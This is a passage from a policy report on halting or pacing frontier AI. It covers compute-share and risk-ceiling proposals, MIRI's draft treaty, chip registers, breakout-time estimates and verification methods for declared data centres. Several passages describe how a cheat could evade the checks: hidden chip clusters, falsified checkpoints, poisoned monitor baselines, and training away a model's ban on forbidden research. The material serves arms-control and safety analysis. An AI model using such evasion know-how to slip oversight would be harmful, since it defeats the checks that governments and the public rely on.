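The project's preferred option, if a government could run it well, is a ceiling on assessed risk. Several independent assessors would have the same access to each company as an employee, and estimate the chance that its operations over a coming period would lead to catastrophe. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below the ceiling. Companies could go faster whenever they had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose a safer AI design even if it was ten times less efficient. They would also have a reason to pressure the assessors. Because each assessment covers only one period, a company might keep its near-term risk low and neglect research whose benefits would only come later.

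The project's example of this option is in terms of risk because the pace would depend on how much safety evidence companies could produce. In the project's 18-month takeoff scenario, a risk ceiling could reduce the chance of irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. With three frontier companies, that is about 1% per company per month. By comparison, US aviation rules tolerate a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. If the companies' risks are independent, three companies at 1% a month would reach a combined 40% in 17 months, but 66% in three years. A monthly ceiling would therefore have to fall if the takeoff took longer, or the extra time could add risk instead of reducing it.

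Every option except the simplest depends heavily on auditors or assessors. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's post noted that the only demonstrated example of employee-level access, which Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR, is voluntary. A company could cooperate while the findings had little effect on it, then withdraw access when an audit threatened to constrain its training.

### Moving resources instead of stopping them

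The Institute for Progress thinks the word "pacing" is too vague to guide policy and defines it as an if-then rule. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, it would have incentives to move compute and staff out of that research. Some would go to diffusion, meaning wider use of existing AI and new applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. The rest would go to making further automation safer, through research on the models themselves or through better defences in society.

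The institute's rule would shift resources in much the same direction as the AI Futures Project's compute minimums. But it would take effect only once a company crossed a threshold, and it would rely on incentives, whereas the project proposes fixed shares. The institute leaves the thresholds to later analysis and is unsure whether they should concern the speed of research or particular dangerous capabilities. It also hasn't decided whether the government should influence where the freed resources go. These open questions make the definition easy to agree with but hard to evaluate, because a high enough threshold would change nothing.

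AI could still improve much faster under this kind of pacing than it does today. Zvi reports that Dean Ball, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, told his readers that he and most of the signatories he knows want something similar, a temporary slowdown to a rate still well above the present one. A person could sincerely support such pacing and oppose every order that would slow AI below its current speed.

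### What a worldwide halt would have to cover

Because MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, it has a longer list of things to restrict. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, and the draft treaty between them cover:

- training new models on a large scale;
- further training of existing models, including reinforcement learning;
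- inference, if existing models are dangerous or can do AI research;
- research into better general-purpose algorithms, more efficient AI chips, and training methods that would escape monitoring;
- the spread of dangerous model weights and algorithmic secrets;
- the production of AI chips, which governments would monitor or, in a stricter version, stop.

The ban on research is the most controversial item. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but argue that a long halt requires it. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and would then need no approval or monitoring. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* puts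 the factor at about 3.5 a year, which would shorten this to under four years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

Limits on large training runs would slow this research but not end it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who could not run large experiments would make more mistakes. Scher speculates that criminal penalties would reduce effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level.

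The importance of progress in algorithms depends on how long the halt lasts. If efficiency tripled in a year, a government could offset the gain by lowering its caps. After a decade at the same rate, the gain would be almost 60,000-fold, and ordinary computers might be enough to train a dangerous model. The AI Futures Project expects a purely American slowdown to last about a year, so its plan can leave people free to improve algorithms. MIRI is planning for a longer halt, so it would have to restrict that work.

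Of the activities on MIRI's list, inference has changed most since the list was written. The treaty's drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, so they concentrated on training and expected companies to keep running existing services such as ChatGPT. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. Scher and colleagues had warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, a halt would have to control inference as well, by more invasive means. A treaty signed now could probably still let people use today's models, but someone would have to check that nobody was using them for forbidden research. Barnett and colleagues suggest that developers write a ban on such research into the rules that govern how their models behave. That could help with models that stay on company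 servers, but someone with a copy of the weights could try to train the ban away.

Each proposal leaves a different set of activities running:

| Proposal | Existing services | Narrow scientific AI | Safety research | People improving algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute to customers | Continue, with more compute | Scientists can use existing models | Large experiments stop | Continues without companies' chips |
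| Minimum compute shares | Get at least 70% | Scientists can use existing models | Gets at least 25%, mostly public | Continues on about 5% |
| Nine-month rule | Continue, with new releases | Continues | Older models only, unless exempt | Continues, with older AI assistants |
| Risk ceiling | Continue if risk is low enough | Probably continues | Pays off if it soon lowers risk | Continues if risk is low enough |
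| Institute for Progress | Expand | Expands | Expands | Mostly continues |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Continue under monitoring | Continues, with encouragement | Evaluations can get exemptions | Illegal for general-purpose AI |

The treaty would let developers continue with applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars, and for some of these they could get permission for training runs above the cap. Frontier companies might find such work harder under the first two American options, which would leave them little or no compute for training new scientific models of their own.

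The proposals differ more deeply on safety research, because people disagree about whether it needs stronger AI. The AI Futures Project prefers slowing AI progress to a long halt because it wants more time with highly capable systems, partly so that they can help with alignment. Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level systems could solve alignment quickly, and think that systems able to solve it would already be dangerous to build. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's international scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, whereas MIRI would not promise it by any date. The scenario is a recommendation written as a story, and the project does not claim that its four American options would produce a ten-year delay.

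## How could AI chips be concentrated and registered so that a halt can be enforced?

Most plans for a halt would enforce it by controlling chips, because data centres are hard to move, whereas people can quickly copy model weights or take what they know to another country.

### Few makers, high prices and large power bills

The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory these chips use. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines that print the chips' finest features. A government that wanted to record every new chip could start at a handful of factories.

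Huawei makes its chips outside this chain, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output of AI computing capacity at less than 4% of Nvidia's. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

A large AI data centre is easier to detect from its power use than a small one. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips, according to the notes to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A site with 100,000 chips would therefore need roughly 200 megawatts, about as much as 160,000 average American homes, while a site with 16 chips would need only about 32 kilowatts. Leading chips also become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a hidden site with a given computing capacity gets harder to spot from its power use.

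### Who has the chips

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count computing capacity in H100-equivalents. A chip that does 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI article, estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running, if chips take three months to install. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a world total of 17.1 million. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the stock may be around 50 million by the end of 2026.

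Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of what the five leading developers used in December 2025: 1.7 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI, 1.6 million at Google DeepMind, 1.2 million at Anthropic, 1.0 million at Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. The total, about 6 million, is less than a third of what chip companies had sold. An order addressed only to these developers would leave most of the world's AI chips unaffected, and another company could rent some of them. A halt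 would therefore have to bind the owners as well. There are few of them, and inventories from five owners would cover most of the stock.

### From sales records to inspected buildings

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives thresholds and deadlines for each step. Inspectors would monitor the factories that make memory and processors, then follow each new chip through packaging, sale and transport to installation at a declared site. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Chip sales between member countries would normally be approved, and sales to non-members would normally be refused. Sales of chip-making machines would need the explicit consent of both the United States and China, because a factory can produce chips for many years, while each chip is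 useful for only a few.

A government could start recording chip sales before agreeing to any treaty, and the records would soon cover most chips. If capacity keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, the chips that exist when recording begins will make up only 16% of the total two years later. The treaty's drafters reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and that 16% would still be millions, so they would register existing chips too.

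Each country would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to submit a register of its chip clusters, with their location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections. It would update the register every 90 days, and would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, since otherwise a country could falsely report chips as broken and keep them.

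Officials would search sales and financial records for undeclared clusters and interview the technicians who build data centres. The drafters think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Even so, they set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. A company could keep two standard eight-chip H100 servers without declaring them, but a third in the same building would put it over the limit. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if they are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second or work together on the same task. The drafters chose 16 mainly because a cluster that size would take about two years to reach the treaty's cap on training runs, and very few private individuals own that many chips. They concede that the limit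 would be hard to enforce.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" but is less definite about numbers. It cites figures from other regulatory proposals, such as 10²⁵ operations for a training run, which is ten times MIRI's cap, and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. That cluster figure corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s, about 6,000 times MIRI's limit for an undeclared cluster. A cluster threshold that high would be far easier to enforce, because sites of that size are hard to hide, but a country could legally keep several sites of 90,000 chips each off the register.

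The two proposals also rely on different tools. MIRI's drafters mainly want to put chips where inspectors can see them. Al Ramiah and colleagues would combine a global registry and identity checks on buyers with limits built into the chips themselves, and argue that the system is liable to collapse if any part is missing. They took most of their mechanisms from earlier work at MIRI, so agreement between the two proposals is not independent support.

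Within the same 120 days, countries would house all clusters above the limit in declared sites that inspectors could reach from an international airport within, say, 12 hours. Large data centres would stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The drafters think authorities could locate the large sites within days or weeks, but moving the smaller clusters might take longer because the declared sites may not have room.

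They also describe a staged version, in which countries declare sites with more than 100,000 chips within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days. This would match what inspectors can handle at first, though it would give a dishonest government more time to hide its smaller clusters. Commercial pressure is already concentrating chips in larger sites. According to Epoch AI, the record size for a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

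A complete register would show governments where the chips are, but inspectors would have to check separately what people use them for.

### Ways to turn chips off

The simplest way to stop a data centre is to close it or cut its power, which governments can do with existing technology. MIRI expects that they could do so without much collateral damage, and its draft treaty would require any chips whose use inspectors could not verify to stay off. Shutting down a data centre also stops everything else in the building. To make inspection easier, the draft asks countries to keep AI chips apart from ordinary servers where they can, which would also make a power cut less disruptive.

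Cloud companies can enforce a halt more selectively, by cutting off one customer while still serving the rest. This is already technically possible, and it could stop OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent the great majority of their chips. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's are Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. All the large providers would have to refuse a banned customer, or it could move to another one. The method does little against Google or Meta, which own most of the chips they use, and it would become less effective if OpenAI and Anthropic bought more of their own. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

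A government could also stop training but leave existing services running. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so replacing the network cables with slower ones could make large-scale training impractical. The equipment is ordinary, but using it to enforce a halt is only a proposal, and new training methods might need less bandwidth.

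Each of these methods requires someone to know where the chips are. Chips that need a renewable licence to run would avoid this problem. Aarne, Fist and Withers argue for such controls in a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Each chip would contain a tamper-resistant circuit that checks for a licence signed with the regulator's secret key. The licence would cover a fixed period or a fixed amount of computation, and the chip would slow down or stop when it ran out. To order a halt, the regulator would stop issuing licences, and even smuggled chips would stop working once theirs ran out. The regulator could also switch off chips for bad reasons, so control of the key would be a serious political question.

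Licensed AI chips of this kind exist only as a design. CNAS estimated that developing a version secure against a capable government would take two to five years, if that government would face major consequences for getting caught. Less secure versions might take months. As of November 2025, MIRI knew of no significant progress and thought development would still take two to five years. Manufacturers would then need more time to replace existing chips or add the mechanism to them. CNAS estimated that one of these routes would take about four years, while MIRI hopes that retrofitting could take one to two years if governments already track the chips.

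That condition matters because an owner nobody can find can refuse to install the update, so licences cannot replace a register of existing chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose several other hardware controls, including caps on the total calculations a chip may do and fixed sets of chips that can connect only to one another. They admit that the hardware mechanisms in particular are not ready for use.

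### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Checking a chip's location is closer to practical use. In the strictest version, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The check can show that a chip sold to a data centre in Malaysia is no longer there, but it cannot stop the chip from working.

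The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. Inspections, company statements or location signals would each qualify, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

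Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do it, though they never put this in writing. Foster cosponsors the bill, so he is not a neutral witness, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. The inspections need only be "periodic", so an owner who knew the schedule could move chips before the auditors arrived. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the text she quotes shows both problems.

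The Chip Security Act was still pending in early December 2026. In November it had been a candidate for the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott cleared three chip-export bills to join the defence bill. The most important would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet published the defence bill's final text.

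If the act passes, it will help with only part of a register. It was written to catch smugglers, and the committee's version covers chips that companies export or transfer within foreign countries. Almost three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so a government preparing a halt would also need a domestic register.

### How long would a cheat need?

Breakout time is how long a party that breaks a halt would need to reach the forbidden capability. Arms controllers use the same idea for nuclear weapons. The 2015 agreement with Iran, for example, aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that others would have time to notice and respond.

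Suppose a government keeps 100,000 H100-equivalents off the register, and the forbidden capability needs a training run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's cap. The size of the run is only an illustration, since nobody knows how large it would have to be. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100s do 10²² operations in 7.3 days, so the hidden chips would do about 8.6 × 10²⁴ a day. They would pass MIRI's cap in under three hours and finish the forbidden run in about 117 days.

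Better algorithms would shorten this. The table shows the time the run would take if algorithms did not improve further, and after two and four years in which they became three times as efficient each year:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | With current algorithms | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 20 years | 2.2 years | 3 months |
| 10,000 | 3.2 years | 4 months | 2 weeks |
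| 100,000 | 4 months | 2 weeks | 1.4 days |
| 660,000 | 18 days | 2 days | 5 hours |

These times leave out the experiments that come before a large run, which could add months, but a cheat who started from an existing model would need less training. The calculation also assumes that the chips work well together, which is harder to achieve when they are spread across fifty buildings instead of housed in one.

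If other countries took three months to notice a hidden project and another month to stop it, they could safely miss at most about 100,000 chips with current algorithms. A register would therefore have to cover 99.5% of 20 million H100-equivalents, or 99.8% of 50 million. At the end of 2025, the five largest owners held all but 29% of compute. That remainder was nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, and registering it would be most of the difficult work.

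A country that expelled the inspectors could break out much faster, because it could also use its declared chips. China's share of the 2025 stock, about 2 million H100-equivalents, could do 10²⁷ operations in six days if it were all connected. American chips could do it in less than one day. In practice, neither country could quickly use all its data centres for a single training run, but registration does not lengthen the breakout time.

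MIRI argues that concentrated chips are easier to monitor and disable, and that a government has less reason to violate the treaty if it expects others to disable its chips. MIRI's draft treaty would also let an executive council limit chip production so that no country could build up a large reserve. If countries dismantled their chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but MIRI decided against this because it wants people to keep the benefits of existing AI. Its plan therefore depends heavily on other governments being willing to act within days of a violation, which is a demanding requirement.

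### Smuggled chips, small sites and better algorithms

The last row of the table resembles a real case. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 in violation of US export controls, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. Public allegations account for almost 300,000, and Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have noticed about a quarter of the diverted chips. Trade records also suggest diversion, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

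So a record of the first sale is not enough. Closer supervision of large buyers might help a good deal, however, because two alleged schemes account for about nine-tenths of the capacity in Epoch's list of diversion cases. One of them led to charges against employees of the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. (Large schemes are also more likely to attract attention, so the undetected trade may be more scattered.)

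Smugglers who bring AI chips into China hide them from the US government, but not necessarily from the Chinese government. Reselling the chips is legal in China and reporters have found dozens of vendors, so the Chinese government could probably find many of the buyers if it wanted an honest register. If it wanted to cheat, it could start with these chips, because American sales records would not show where they were. The drafters would then rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. These methods would work best if the chips were gathered at one large site, which anyone planning a fast training run would want.

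A cheat could instead spread the work over many small sites. Hiding 100,000 chips in clusters of 16 would take 6,250 locations and more than $3 billion at the prices MIRI quotes. A hundred such clusters (1,600 chips) would cost about $50 million and could in principle exceed MIRI's training cap in a week, but they would need 20 years for the larger run in the example. Slow connections between the sites would add to the time, although researchers might find ways to train with less communication.

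The draft treaty prohibits splitting clusters to avoid registration and treats sites that train together as one cluster. Countries need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, and they need not register loose chips. If this proved too lax, the treaty's technical body could lower the limit from 16 to 8. For now, small sites are a bigger threat to the treaty's cap than to a ban on models at or beyond the present frontier.

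Better algorithms are the hardest problem, because they make every hidden chip more dangerous. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, inspectors would have to lower the size limit for undeclared clusters at the same rate to keep the same protection. The limit would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years, and a single H100 would exceed it after three. Inspectors already expect trouble finding clusters of 100. MIRI's drafters think that if the limit ever fell far enough to cover consumer computers, monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

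Both proposals would let officials change the thresholds quickly. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Inspectors would also see the training code for permitted medium-sized runs and could test the resulting models to learn how capable a model developers could train with a given amount of compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the threshold whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before.

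These rules would keep the legal threshold up to date, but they would not make small clusters easier to find. The drafters mainly address this by proposing a ban on research into better algorithms. If restrictions cut the yearly gain from better algorithms from threefold to 1.3-fold, the erosion that would otherwise take three years would take about twelve. Restrictions will be harder to maintain if existing models can do the research, because a few hidden chips could then run those models. The drafters say their treaty would probably be sufficient if countries adopted it soon, but might not be if they wait.

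## How could each party check that the others had stopped?

To catch the kind of secret training run that Anthropic fears could give a cheat the lead, inspectors would have to find any large data centres that a country had failed to declare and work out what the declared ones were doing. A cheat would presumably exploit whichever job the inspectors did worse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, therefore judges a verification system by its weakest part. The paper focuses on work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so most of its methods could help to enforce a ban on frontier training but not MIRI's limit of 16 undeclared chips.

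### Finding data centres that nobody declared

A chip register would narrow the search. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about the AI Futures Project's international plan, reports the project's estimate that the US and China together could track down 98.5% of existing chips. But 1.5% of 20 million H100-equivalents is still 300,000. Working together, they could finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about 39 days, far less than the four months other countries might need to notice and stop it. (The missing chips would probably have many owners, so a single cheat might control only some of them.)

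Inspectors could look for the rest by following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, searching satellite and infrared images for suspicious buildings, and asking the suppliers of other data centre equipment whom they had sold it to. Nuclear inspectors visit plants during construction to check for hidden rooms, and AI inspectors could do the same. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could evade most of these checks, for instance by building underground or underwater. But evading one check can expose the state to another. Few companies have built an underwater data centre, for example, and their employees might reveal the project.

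The Institute for Progress expects intelligence agencies to do much of this checking, especially if governments reach a deal before the technology is ready. It wants US agencies to track foreign compute much as they track nuclear material. The agencies could start without anyone's consent, although other countries might not believe their findings.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers. Each layer, if fully built, could in principle verify compliance on its own.

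| Layer | What it measures | Secrets at risk | How it can fail | Maturity in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Models, code and data on each chip | Models, code and data | Flaws or backdoors in the chip | Early versions on sale, probably hackable |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips or servers | Anything in the traffic | Encryption, or traffic that bypasses the tap | Main analysis problem unsolved |
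| Analog sensors, with recomputation | Power use, heat and similar signals | Little from the signals, much from recomputation | Hidden work fits within the margin of error | Sensors simple, analysis unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Trade secrets | A small, loyal team | Ready to set up |
| Staff interviews | Whether employees' accounts agree | Trade secrets | Good liars | Ready to set up |
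| National intelligence | Human sources, communications, computers | Potentially anything | Good counterintelligence | Already operating |

Security features in the chips would show inspectors most clearly what the chips were doing. A chip would run only approved system software, which would record the chip's work and sign the record so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced some of the necessary features, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used existing versions to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. However, the same chip would do the work and record it, and in a US–China agreement each side would have to rely on chips that the other might have designed. Security researchers have often broken such features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules. Manufacturers usually cannot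 fix a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of this trouble, because both sides can agree on a simple design and take some of the devices apart to check them. One such device, a network tap, records data as it passes between chips or servers. Traffic between individual chips can reach about a terabyte per second, so a tap there could store only random samples. Tapping the slower links between servers is easier but reveals less. Inspectors would then have to show that the declared program alone produced the traffic, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

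Sensors have advanced since Baker and colleagues wrote. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing into a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI work. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted work (inference and idling). The model then flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted inference, the model detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

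These are very good results for such a simple measurement, but if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording the monitor learns from, the monitor can classify training as permitted work and later miss it without raising any alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording. They would also need to look for patterns across many chips, because at Kimpson's rate, 100,000 chips with separate monitors would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour.

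Methods that rely on people need much less preparation. Employees could see some of what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly in person, and receive rewards for reporting violations. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google 1,254 to Gemini. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small, carefully vetted group, and automating AI R&D makes small groups more capable. Whistleblowing and interviews may therefore work best now and become less reliable as AI systems take over more of the research. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems doing engineering work could be trained to report violations, though a party that wanted to cheat could remove this training.

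### Checking one declared data centre

Suppose an agreement permits a developer to do one training run on 10,000 H100 chips, and the developer declares that the run took 30 days. Inspectors want to know whether the declared run happened and whether the developer used the chips for anything else.

The developer loads its code, its data, a record of the order in which the model saw the data, and its checkpoints into a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have secured. Checkpoints are copies of the model's weights saved at intervals during training. Meters on the servers' power supplies record how long the chips were active.

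Inspectors then pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. For each pair, they load the earlier checkpoint, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the later checkpoint. If 5% of the intervals between checkpoints had been falsely declared, 60 random samples would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. In a run with 2,000 intervals, rerunning 60 would take about 3% of the original computation. To check a service instead of a training run, inspectors would rerun a random sample of customers' prompts.

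The results will rarely match exactly, because AI chips introduce small random variations. A difference much larger than these variations would cause means that the declared process probably did not produce the declared model, but it would not show what the chips had done instead. An honest developer might also fail the check because the inspectors' hardware behaved differently.

A match isn't conclusive either. A developer could cheat by writing "training" code that copies in weights from somewhere else, or by joining records of two different runs so that only one interval in 2,000 looks wrong. Inspectors who sampled 60 intervals would find that one only 3% of the time. They would therefore need to run tests that take little compute on every interval, and check that the code really trains a model. They could also require the developer to start from random weights and put the data in random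 order, which makes a fake run much harder to construct. Random ordering doesn't work, however, when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as happens in much reinforcement learning.

To find out whether the chips did anything else, inspectors would compare the hours they were active with the hours the declared run should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

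Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the developer gets in practice. In the example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and an H100 can do about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at its peak. If the developer declares a training run of 8 × 10²⁴ operations and inspectors assume 40% utilisation, the run accounts for about 5.6 million chip-hours. The other 1.6 million would allow a hidden run of more than 2 × 10²⁴ operations, over twice MIRI's cap.

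The gap could also have an innocent explanation. An honest developer who achieved 31% utilisation instead of 40% would produce the same numbers. A developer who secretly achieved 50% instead of 40% could declare a run that seemed to use all the chip-hours and still have a fifth of them to spare. Utilisation varies from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work and the hardware, so inspectors would need good estimates for each kind of job. Baker and colleagues propose that if a result is ambiguous, inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and perhaps demand that the data centre stop work temporarily.

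A halt on all training would spare inspectors much of this, because they would only need to confirm that the chips were running permitted models. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in this approach but warns against putting most of the field's effort into it. The AI Futures Project would start with inference-only verification before moving on to verified training. Compute shares and caps on training runs both allow some training, so governments using them would need the harder checks too. Confirming which model is running also doesn't show what people are using it for, which matters if existing models can do AI research.

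### What people had built by late 2026

Several teams are now building parts of these systems, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the work of two. Amodo, a hardware company, is making a pilot system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing is running tests on H100 servers with a government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the checks. The red team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. This description comes from the companies themselves, and both work in this field commercially, but a published failure would be valuable evidence.

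Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method in which a provider commits to a particular model and then proves that each answer came from it. This would stop a company from declaring one model and serving another. A proof about one answer does not show that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors would still have to account for the remaining computation.

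More people are also getting involved. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a one-day meeting on verification in May 2026, about twice the number the Institute for Progress counts as working in the field, though many attendees presumably have other jobs. Funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of monitoring devices, and another $2–10 million expected for a wider range of hardware mechanisms after a 2025 announcement.

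It is hard to say when the technology will be ready. Baker and colleagues recommend building and piloting it, then having world-class experts attack it, and only then mass-producing it. Pilots began only recently. Network taps and sensors could probably be ready sooner than the two to five years estimated for licensed chips, because technicians can add them to existing servers. But precise accounting might require one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions. Inspectors could use fewer devices if they accepted larger errors.

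### A consortium to speed up the work

The Institute for Progress thinks verification needs an organisation responsible for having the technology ready in time. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium, which industry and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead jointly. Members would agree on what they want to verify and by when, then give grants to the teams working on it. Philanthropists could set up the consortium on their own, but the institute thinks leading AI companies may not cooperate deeply unless the government helps lead it.

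The consortium would begin by providing hardware, since researchers can't easily test monitoring devices without the machines those devices are meant to monitor. One advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, so a good testing cluster might cost tens of millions. AI and cloud companies would donate equipment, which researchers would be free to tamper with and even break. Small prizes would reward progress on well-defined problems, such as recognising training from power measurements.

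A larger contest would give competing teams their own clusters and have them make mock agreements about how the clusters are used. Teams could win prizes by cheating without getting caught, or by proving that another team had cheated. This would provide some of the evidence the field most needs about how often a motivated cheat succeeds. However, each cluster would use less than one megawatt, enough for only about 500 chips, and few contestants would have the resources of a national intelligence agency.

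The consortium would then build a fully verifiable data centre to test whether the devices work together at a reasonable cost. US intelligence agencies would try to defeat it. Separately, the institute wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to pay for complete prototypes and the National Science Foundation to fund the underlying science. Much of this could be useful even if nobody orders a halt. For example, companies could prove to one another that they were not training models on dangerous virology data.

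### What carries over from arms control

Anthropic's example of successful verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles by 1991. Each let the other's inspectors watch the destruction, and for 13 years each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. So bitter rivals can accept intrusive inspection. But the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile, which American intelligence had detected after the inspections ended. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has also often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker and colleagues.

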